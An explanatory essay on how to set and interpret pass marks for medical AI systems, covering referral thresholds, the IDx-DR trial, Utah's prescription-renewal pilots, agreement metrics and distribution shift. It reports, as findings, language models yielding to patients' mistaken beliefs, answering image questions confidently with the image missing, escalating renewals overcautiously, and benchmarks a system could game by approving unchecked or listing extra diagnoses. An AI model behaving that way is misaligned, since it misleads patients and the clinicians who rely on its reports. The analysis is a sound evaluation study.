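Official documents can name a benchmark without setting a pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions under a temporary exemption from state licensing rules. It lists a "physician concordance rate" among the benchmarks but gives no figure for it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials later assured the state's medical licensing board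 that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Without a figure, they would have to decide what counts as a miss after seeing the results. Another benchmark in the agreement is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, and a system that approved requests without checking them carefully would score well on it.

### From harms to a referral threshold

Many image classifiers estimate each patient's probability of disease, and the developer chooses the probability above which the system refers the patient. Lowering this threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, which means higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The choice of threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

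Call the harm of a false alarm C_FP and the harm of a miss C_FN. For a patient whose probability of disease is p:

expected harm of referring = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected harm of not referring = p × C_FN

Referring is the better choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the team judges a miss to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. Among patients at that threshold, 19 out of 20 will be healthy, and the team has accepted their wasted visits in order to find the one who is ill.

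Nobody can look up how bad these harms are. In eye screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary specialist visit and some worry, while a miss can delay treatment until the next yearly photograph and sometimes leads to loss of sight. A patient who loses a day's pay for the visit may weigh these harms differently from an ophthalmologist. Every threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, even if the team never states one. Referring only patients whose estimated probability of disease is above 20% treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm.

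The formula also assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about five in a hundred of the patients given a 5% probability of disease have it. The developer has to check this on real data and cannot assume it holds for a language model that writes "I am 95% confident".

The threshold applies to one patient, but a pass mark covers a whole group, so the number of sick people in the group also matters. We can compare two settings of an imaginary system on 1,000 people, again treating one miss as equal to 19 false alarms.

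| Share with the disease | Sensitivity / specificity | Misses | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 87% / 91% | 31.2 | 68.4 | 661 |
| 24% | 95% / 80% | 12 | 152 | 380 |
| 2% | 87% / 91% | 2.6 | 88.2 | 138 |
| 2% | 95% / 80% | 1 | 196 | 215 |

The more sensitive setting does less harm than the less sensitive one where the disease is common, but more where it is rare. A clinic that copies another clinic's pass mark may therefore pick the wrong system, even if both agree on how bad a missed case is.

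### A mark fixed in advance: IDx-DR

The trial of IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor's reading, is still a good model of how to set a fixed pass mark. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Staff at each practice photographed the patients' eyes for the program. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those by majority vote. Their grades were the reference standard.

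IDx paid for the trial but could not adjust anything during it. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient, did all the maintenance and held the images and results until the data were final. The graders, clinic staff and statisticians never saw the software's output during the trial, and nobody analysed the results partway through.

The number of patients followed from the mark. To show that sensitivity is above some level p₀, when the developer expects it to be p₁, the usual formula for the number of diseased patients is:

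n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z is 1.04 for an 85% chance of passing and 1.28 for a 90% chance. The trial was designed to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less, with an expected sensitivity of 85%, which gives (0.849 + 0.370)² / 0.01, or 149 patients with the disease. For specificity, the corresponding levels were 77.5% and 82.5%. That gap is half as wide, and the planned sample was 682 patients without the disease, which matches the formula for a 90% chance of passing. Partway through, the trial recruited patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough patients with the disease, and used a prespecified correction to specificity.

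| | Level to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. For specificity, the whole confidence interval lies above the endpoint. For sensitivity, the estimate is above 85% but the interval extends down to 81.8%. The formal test required the trial only to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and a system with a true sensitivity of 80% would have passed more than a third of the time. The trial had 198 diseased patients, and would have needed nearly 900 to put the lower limit above 85% with the same estimate. This was not improper, since the plan stated both the endpoints and the values to be ruled out. But anyone who reads that a system "had to exceed 85%"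 should check whether this applied to the estimate or to the lower confidence limit.

The trial also shows why the plan must cover missing results. Of the 892 people who completed all procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the specialist centre. If the program had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%, still enough to pass. The program rejected the photographs of another 33 people as too poor, and ten of those people had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would bring sensitivity down to 173 out of 208, or 83%. That would be harsh if the clinic sends patients without a result for another examination, but fair if it sends them home.

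An almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. In the trial, the specialists saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program's pictures showed, and clinic staff with four hours' training took those pictures. If IDx had set its pass mark just below 97%, a useful system would have failed.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR partly on these results, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics (2018), has since renamed it LumineticsCore. Other systems have since had their own trials. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that one of them, EyeArt, correctly detected the presence and severity of disease in 97% of the eyes analysed. A single figure like this can't be compared with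 a pass mark like IDx-DR's, because it combines misses and false alarms.

### No worse than clinicians

A hospital that wants an AI system to take over work its clinicians already do may care less about a fixed score than about whether patients would be worse off. It can require that the system perform worse than the clinicians by no more than a stated margin, a standard statisticians call non-inferiority.

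Suppose the clinicians' sensitivity is 85% and the margin is 5 points. The system must then show a sensitivity above 80%, and to show it the lower end of its 95% confidence interval has to be above 80%. If the system finds 86% of the diseased patients, the simplest formula for that lower limit is:

lower limit = 0.86 − 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / number of diseased patients)

| Diseased patients in the test | Lower limit if the system scores 86% | Verdict | Chance that a system whose true sensitivity is 86% passes |
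|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | Fails | 46% |
| 200 | 81% | Passes | 70% |
| 400 | 83% | Passes | 91% |

A system with the same score fails when tested on 100 patients and passes when tested on 200. The last column is the most useful for planning. It shows that a developer who recruits 200 diseased patients still has a 30% chance of failing with a system that is slightly better than the clinicians. Finding 400 diseased patients means recruiting about 1,700 people if 24% of them have the disease, and 20,000 if 2% do. More exact formulas reduce the lower limits by up to two points, so the plan should also name the formula.

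This calculation treats the clinicians' 85% as exact. If that figure came from a separate group of 200 diseased patients, it would be uncertain too. The system's 1-point lead would then have a margin of error of 6.9 points either way. The system could be as much as 5.9 points worse than the clinicians, so it would fail. Having the clinicians and the system judge the same patients usually reduces the margin of error, because both tend to get the same cases wrong.

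Choosing the margin means deciding how many more missed cases are acceptable. Among 1,000 people of whom 240 have the disease, a margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity allows 12 more missed cases. A hospital might accept that if the system reaches people who now get no examination, but refuse it if the system replaces an available specialist. Each new system should also be tested against the original standard. If the next system only has to come within 5 points of this one, and its successor within 5 points of that, sensitivity can fall by 15 points in three rounds even though every system passes.

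The clinicians may also set a poor standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% or 73% of the disease, measured against the grading scale that the IDx-DR trial used. With a 5-point margin, a program that missed two-thirds of the disease could have matched the doctors in two of those studies, so a fixed mark made more sense there.

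### A limit on dangerous errors

Sensitivity and agreement give every mistake the same weight, whether it delays a skin cream or sends home a patient with a heart attack. A system that can do serious harm therefore needs a separate limit on serious errors. Even if that limit is zero, a system that meets it in testing can still make serious errors in clinical use.

If each case carries a probability p of a dangerous error, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible is the one for which this chance is 5%, and solving for it gives approximately:

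p = 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 3 / 250, or 1.2%, after 250 cases without one. That would mean 1,200 harmful errors in 100,000 cases. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes 3,000 cases without a harmful error, and ruling out one above one in ten thousand takes 30,000. A single harmful error among the 250 raises the highest plausible rate to 1.9%.

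Routine cases give even weaker evidence about rare dangers. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatric clinic that renews prescriptions with AI, requires the system to refer a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts. If such signs appear in 2% of requests, 250 requests would include about five of these patients, and a system that caught all five could still be missing up to 45% of such patients overall. Testing with routine cases alone would take too long, so the examiner has to write cases that include the danger. A system that catches all of 300 such cases is probably missing no more than 1%, at least of patients who express themselves as the case writers imagined.

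Somebody also has to decide which errors are dangerous, preferably before seeing which ones the system made. In Utah, Doctronic grades every disagreement between its system and the reviewing clinicians on a published scale of medical risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, all the early cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". This is a sound way to weigh errors, but it covers only those a clinician noticed, and the results would be more credible if somebody other than the company did the grading.

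### Testing a real mark: 98%, then 99%

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's agreement sets numerical pass marks. Physicians review the first 250 renewal requests before any prescription goes to the pharmacy, and they must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent, and must agree in more than 99%. The requests are for drugs that the patient already takes. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), the eligible drugs include common antidepressants such as sertraline but not lithium or antipsychotics.

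Five disagreements in 250 make exactly 98%, which is not above 98%, so the system may have at most four. In the next 1,000 it may have at most nine. The binomial formula then gives the chance of passing for any true rate of agreement:

| True agreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
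| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The first mark separates good systems from weaker ones rather poorly. A system with a true rate of 97%, below the standard, passes about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% fails 11% of the time. The second mark is far stricter, mainly because it allows only half the rate of disagreement. It also covers four times as many cases, so a weak system is less likely to pass by luck. A system needs a true rate near 99.5%, well above either published figure, to be fairly certain of passing both.

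The second mark would catch nearly every weak system that passed the first, but only after prescriptions had gone out, because physicians review renewals afterward in that stage. A system with 97% agreement that passed the first 250 by luck would produce about 30 disagreements in the next 1,000. If that worries the state, it could lengthen the first stage. With 1,000 requests reviewed in advance and the same 98% mark, a system could have at most 19 disagreements and still pass, while a system with 97% agreement would average 30.

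Retakes and repeat requests from the same patient can weaken these figures. If a company may start again with a fresh 250 requests after each failure, a system at 97% has about an even chance of passing within five attempts. The calculation also assumes that requests are independent, but Legion's mark counts requests, and one patient may make several. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many of its users come straight back for a second or third prescription. A physician who accepts a patient's first renewal will probably accept the others, so 250 requests from 120 patients provide less evidence than 250 independent ones. Counting patients, as Doctronic's agreement does, avoids this problem.

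### Why high agreement can mislead

The physician's answers are not a reference standard, so the system's agreement rate with the physician can be too high or too low for reasons that have little to do with the system's quality.

Reviewers who see the system's answer first tend to accept it. Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of requests and busy reviewers accept four-fifths of those errors. They object to only 1% of its answers, so agreement is 99%, and the system passes Legion's first mark 89% of the time.

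Easy cases have a similar effect. If only one renewal request in a hundred should be refused, a program that approved everything would reach 99% agreement with a perfect physician. The same problem arises with two dermatologists who call nearly every lesion benign, and it has the same remedy, which here means reporting agreement separately for the requests that the physicians would have refused.

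Disagreement between doctors, by contrast, makes the mark harder to pass. If a reviewer works independently and makes the wrong call on 5% of requests, a system that never made a mistake would agree with that reviewer 95% of the time and pass the 98% mark about once in 200 attempts. So a system that passes easily is working on very easy cases, with exceptionally consistent reviewers, or with reviewers who defer to it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

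Low agreement with clinicians does not prove that a system is bad. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) cites a study of 461 virtual urgent-care visits in which an AI system and the clinicians made matching recommendations in only 56.8% of visits. Experts who compared the two rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the clinicians' in 67.1%. A pass mark that required high agreement with the clinicians would have failed the system despite its better ratings.

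### The human baseline

A sensible pass mark for agreement therefore starts from how often physicians agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now expects companies to publish, every quarter, how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between humans. Companies must also give the date of each move to a new phase and the benchmark results that triggered it. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that Doctronic's reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another.

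Equal disagreement rates are reassuring only if the samples are large enough to measure them precisely. Suppose physicians disagree with the AI on 9% of 250 requests and with each other on 9% of another 250. The difference between the two rates is zero, give or take 5 percentage points, so physicians could still disagree with the AI about 50% more often than with each other. Narrowing that margin to 2 points takes about 1,600 requests in each group.

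The agreement rate also depends on which requests get a second opinion. In Doctronic's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and mostly sided with the AI. These reviews can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician approved. They also can't provide a baseline for how often physicians agree with each other, because doctors differ most on disputed requests. A proper baseline requires two physicians to decide independently on a random sample of all requests, without seeing the AI's recommendations. The same sample would also show how often physicians agree with the AI when they can't defer to it.

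### What counts as agreement

The wording of the pass mark can change the result more than any improvement to the system. Doctronic's published study of its diagnostic chatbot and its published data from Utah show how large this effect can be.

The diagnostic study covers 500 consecutive urgent-care visits in March 2025. Each patient described the problem to the chatbot, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician who had received the note then saw the patient by video. Afterwards a language model compared the chatbot's note with the clinician's.

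| Source | What counted as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 urgent-care visits | Same leading diagnosis | 81% |
| | Same leading diagnosis, after a physician reread the mismatches | About 88% |
| | Any of the AI's top four diagnoses matched | 95.4% |
| | Compatible treatment plans | 99.2% |
| Utah renewals | Physician accepted the AI's decision, whether to renew or to escalate | About 85% |
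| | First physician accepted a recommended renewal | 91% |
| | First or second physician accepted a recommended renewal | 97% |

The gap between 81% and 99.2% is partly reasonable. Two clinicians who disagree about which virus is causing a sore throat will both recommend rest and fluids, and the patient loses nothing. This is why Hayat and colleagues argue for judging by the plan. But their examples show how loose "compatible" can be. For a woman with a sore throat, the chatbot's leading diagnosis was a viral infection, and it advised antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just had strep, diagnosed the woman with it too and decided to treat it. The language model counted these plans as matching, although one starts treatment and the other waits for a test.

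The clinicians had read the chatbot's note before the visit, and several of their published notes refer back to it for the patient's history, so some of the 99.2% agreement is bound to reflect the chatbot's influence. When a physician reread 97 mismatched pairs, he or she judged the chatbot's note better in 35 and the clinician's better in 9. The diagnoses were actually the same in 36, and 17 were unclear. However, the physician could tell which notes came from the chatbot, and all the study's authors own shares in Doctronic. To their credit, they state that the findings "show agreement, not accuracy", because nobody followed up the patients to confirm their diagnoses.

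Fortune (2026) omits that caveat when it reports the company's claim that its system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. It doesn't mention treatment plans or that the clinicians had read the AI's note. Doctronic's proposal to Utah also cites the study to support renewing prescriptions, which the study did not test.

The renewal data show the same spread. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They found 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Overall, they agreed with about 85% of the system's decisions (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). These rates are all uncertain because the physicians worked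 for Doctronic and the sample was small.

All three renewal rates fall short of the 98% that Utah asks of Legion, but the state described Doctronic's early results as encouraging. Both positions are defensible. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a patient's time, and a physician who asks for a blood test has not necessarily found a mistake. Counting these the same as a dangerous renewal would push the company to make its system less cautious. A better pass mark for renewals would leave overcautious escalations out of the pass rate and report them separately. It would count a request for more information as a disagreement unless a second physician, deciding blind, would have renewed without it. It would also allow no renewal that a physician rates as a serious risk.

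## Why results on expert-chosen cases may not hold for real patients

Even a carefully built test with a sensible pass mark can give the wrong impression of how well a system will perform in a clinic, because the patients there differ from the test cases. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it is used on. It has several causes, and a system can perform well under one and badly under another, so each needs its own check before release.

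### Fewer patients have the disease

In the imaginary examination of 200 people, half had the disease, and sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value were all 90%. Suppose a clinic uses the same system on 1,000 people, 20 of whom have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 18 | 98 | 116 |
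| System clears | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value falls to 18 / 116, or about 16%, so roughly five of every six people the system flags are healthy. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease, here 2%. People the system clears can be more confident than before that they are healthy, since 882 of the 884 are. Overall accuracy is still 90%, so it does not reflect the change. Specificity would have to rise to about 98.2% for half of the flagged people to be ill.

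Hospitals already have this problem with their sepsis alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of it every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

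| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Specificity was above 80% at every site, but at least 74% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The scores also don't transfer between sites, since Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

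A hospital can check for this before release without running the system. It puts the share of last year's patients who had the disease into the formula, along with the sensitivity and specificity from the examination. The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can change as well. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis of the four, but its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because its specificity was much higher.

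### Clear cases and unclear ones

Sensitivity depends on how ill the sick patients are. Suppose a system catches 98% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. If experts choose mostly obvious cases for a test, so that 80% are advanced, the system's sensitivity is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%. In a clinic where only 30% of cases are advanced, it is about 71%. Specificity likewise depends on which people without the disease are tested, because healthy volunteers are easier to clear than patients with a disease that looks similar.

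This probably explains part of the difference between the sepsis results. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth and 0.82 at Michigan. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and nearly a day at Michigan, so MetroHealth presumably had more patients with minor problems that were clearly not sepsis.

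Experts have good reasons to choose clear cases. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) used 56 cases from a national collection, half of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and half of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage. The researchers selected cases with a clear primary diagnosis and excluded those in which other serious illnesses might confuse the diagnosis. This made the marking very consistent, with a kappa of 0.95 between the two markers. But people with COPD are often elderly and have heart disease too, and a doctor has to work out which of the two is making them breathless.

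Tests with one disease per case can also hide a system's tendency to stop at the first abnormality it finds, because a system that does this still gets full marks on an X-ray with only one. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 unusual cases from real practice. A senior orthopaedic surgeon marked all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the marks. The systems tended to stop reading an image at the first finding, and their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate on them would not predict the rate in an ordinary clinic. They are more useful for finding faults that an ordinary test would miss.

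The examiner can check whether the chosen cases favoured the system by testing it on every eligible patient from a few consecutive weeks, including those with mild or complicated illness. The examiner should then report results separately by severity and by number of illnesses. Nobody can yet score the cases without a firm diagnosis, but the examiner can follow those patients for some months, or ask clinicians whether the system's output made the uncertainty clear and suggested a sensible next step.

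Evaluators should count the patients they exclude, even when the reason is technical. Epic's developers advise ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

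### Facts that nobody has gathered yet

A written case already contains the facts that lead to the diagnosis, but on the ward somebody must first decide which facts to look for. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, measured how much accuracy language models lose when they have to make that decision. They used the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain, each with one of four diseases, such as appendicitis. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston. In one version of the test, three language models got all the information at once. In the other, they got only the history of the present illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans.

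| Model | Everything supplied | Had to request information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| Open Assistant | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Each model's score fell by 11 to 13 points. WizardLM's output included a request for a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although the guidelines for all four diseases call for one. These models are now very old, and some also failed at tasks that would be trivial for current models, such as identifying whether a laboratory value was above or below a printed range. The doctors in the study took only the version with all the information supplied, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen in the other version.

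In a later study, *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) gave language models the records of 1,000 random admissions from the same database. These patients had an average of 14.4 diagnostic codes each, whereas an exam question has a single diagnosis. Google's Gemini 2.5 did best, with a hit rate of 97.4%.

That rate covers fewer than half of the codes. The records in the study did not include patients' medical history, physical examinations or heart tracings. A second language model therefore excluded every diagnosis that it classified as impossible to infer from the available data.

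| What happened to the 14,403 codes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini found the diagnosis | 5,767 | 40% |
| Gemini missed it | 154 | 1% |
| Set aside | 8,482 | 59% |

Setting codes aside is partly justified, because some, such as homelessness, are not diagnoses, and a model cannot detect an irregular heartbeat without a heart tracing. But the patient still has the irregular heartbeat, and a doctor at the bedside could detect it by feeling the pulse. From the result, a hospital can learn that the model reads a record well, but very little about what it would miss because the record leaves out information.

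The score also depends on which model judges the answers. GPT-4.1's hit rate was 99.8% when the older GPT-4 Turbo judged its answers and 96.8% when GPT-4.1 judged them itself. No clinician checked either judge's decisions. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for the company Rhazes AI, did not count false alarms, because an extra diagnosis may be a real illness that the hospital bill omitted. A model could therefore improve its score by suggesting more diseases. GPT-4.1's most common miss was low potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm and is easy to treat.

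Newer tests make the model talk to a simulated patient. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which builds its patients from real hospital records, scored models between 4.4 and 5.0 out of 5 for questioning skills, but the models repeated questions, failed to ask about past illnesses and handled uncertainty poorly. In the simulated psychiatric interviews of *MentalHospital* (2026), 14 medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures, and eight experts beat it by 37. The best models did better than the experts on expressed empathy and choice of treatment. Models seem to be weaker at gathering information from patients than at using it.

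A developer can check for this weakness by repeating an evaluation with less information. The system first gets only what the clinic knew when the patient arrived, then the examination findings, then the test results. When Wang and colleagues did this, accuracy for COPD was between 82% and 93% at every stage, but for the rare disease the accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 32% to 71% once it had the later results. The 32% figure applies to clinics without quick access to those tests.

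### Photographs from a busy clinic

An image classifier's accuracy depends on the camera, the room and the person taking the picture. Google's eye-screening system detected diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Thailand seemed an ideal place to use it because the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them.

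The system rejected photographs below a set quality to avoid guesswork. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

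Rejected photographs can outweigh the benefit of an accurate system. In the imaginary clinic of 1,000 people, suppose the system rejects photographs from 20% of patients, whether or not they are ill, and the clinic refers all of those patients. Referrals rise from 116 to about 293, and the share of referred patients who have the disease drops from 16% to 6%. Sensitivity and specificity on the remaining photographs are still 90%, so a report that covers only usable images would not show the problem.

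During the study, Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a large prospective study in the Thai screening programme, reports that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Laboratory tests had predicted this accuracy quite well, but not the extra work. The clinics still referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as diabetic eye disease.

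A high rejection rate is one of the easier problems to find in advance. A clinic's staff can take photographs with their own equipment for a week or two, and the developer can count how many the system rejects.

### Patients who are sure they know what is wrong

Exam questions describe symptoms neutrally, but a patient may arrive convinced of a diagnosis and describe their symptoms in a way that supports it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated this in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, using 1,273 MedQA questions. A language model played the patient through three rounds of conversation. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and emphasised the facts that supported it without leaving out the rest. The tested model then picked one of the four answers.

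| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a mistaken belief | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |

The weakest model's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Zuo and colleagues add that in every model more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief, but the fall in accuracy is better evidence that the belief influenced the models. Each question has three wrong answers, so random errors would match the belief a third of the time. Errors the models would have made anyway would match it more often, because the simulated patients believed the most tempting wrong answer.

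Telling the models to watch for biased patients helped little. For most models, accuracy recovered by 10 to 39 points when a different model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the finished conversation and gave the diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to separating the conversation from the diagnosis. However, the original models also gave their diagnoses in a separate step after the conversation, so much of the gain may come from using a model that reasons better.

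Real people cause problems that a simulation may not reproduce. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

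The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full text of the scenarios. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring, since one match was enough and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, but the comparison with the control group does not have that problem. For the choice of action, the models scored 56.3% alone, and people using them scored at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

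In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below what the models managed alone. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important facts. Even when the models suggested the right condition, many participants failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and gave people little help in telling which were right. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

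Medical exam questions and simulated users, the usual substitutes for real users, did not predict these failures. The models scored above 80% on some sets of MedQA questions related to scenarios where their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This mismatch is also a reason to treat Zuo and colleagues' percentages as evidence that false beliefs can mislead a model, not as an estimate of how often patients will mislead one.

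The participants were healthy people acting out scenarios, and the models date from 2024. The finding also matters less for a tool that only doctors use. But a developer whose system talks to patients should test it with people like its future users. For each scenario, the test should measure how often the system is right when given the full text, how often the right condition comes up in conversation, and how often the person identifies it afterwards. With 100 people, a result of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is small enough to reveal a gap as large as this one.

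### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the test but not in the clinic. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested for shortcuts by removing or changing the images in multiple-choice questions from two medical journals.

| Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine*, with images | 80.9% | 80.0% |
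| The same, without images | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| *JAMA*, with images | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| The same, without images | 82.9% | 74.9% |
| 175 questions that need the image, with it | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| The same, without it | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| 40 questions with the original image | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| The same, with an image that fits another option | 51.7% | 47.5% |

Most of the JAMA questions evidently don't test image reading, since GPT-5 lost less than 4 points without the pictures. Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer the 175 questions from the text, but both models scored about 37% on them without the pictures, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to 20%. The original options must have contained a clue or helped the model recall a question from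 its training data.

Hospitals should worry that the models answered when they should have said that the image was missing. A good guess is not a fault in itself, since doctors also guess from the patient's history before they see the scan. GPT-4o behaved most safely, often refusing to answer, but had the lowest score, 3.4%. The results with swapped images are harder to interpret, because some of the new images may have been more difficult to read.

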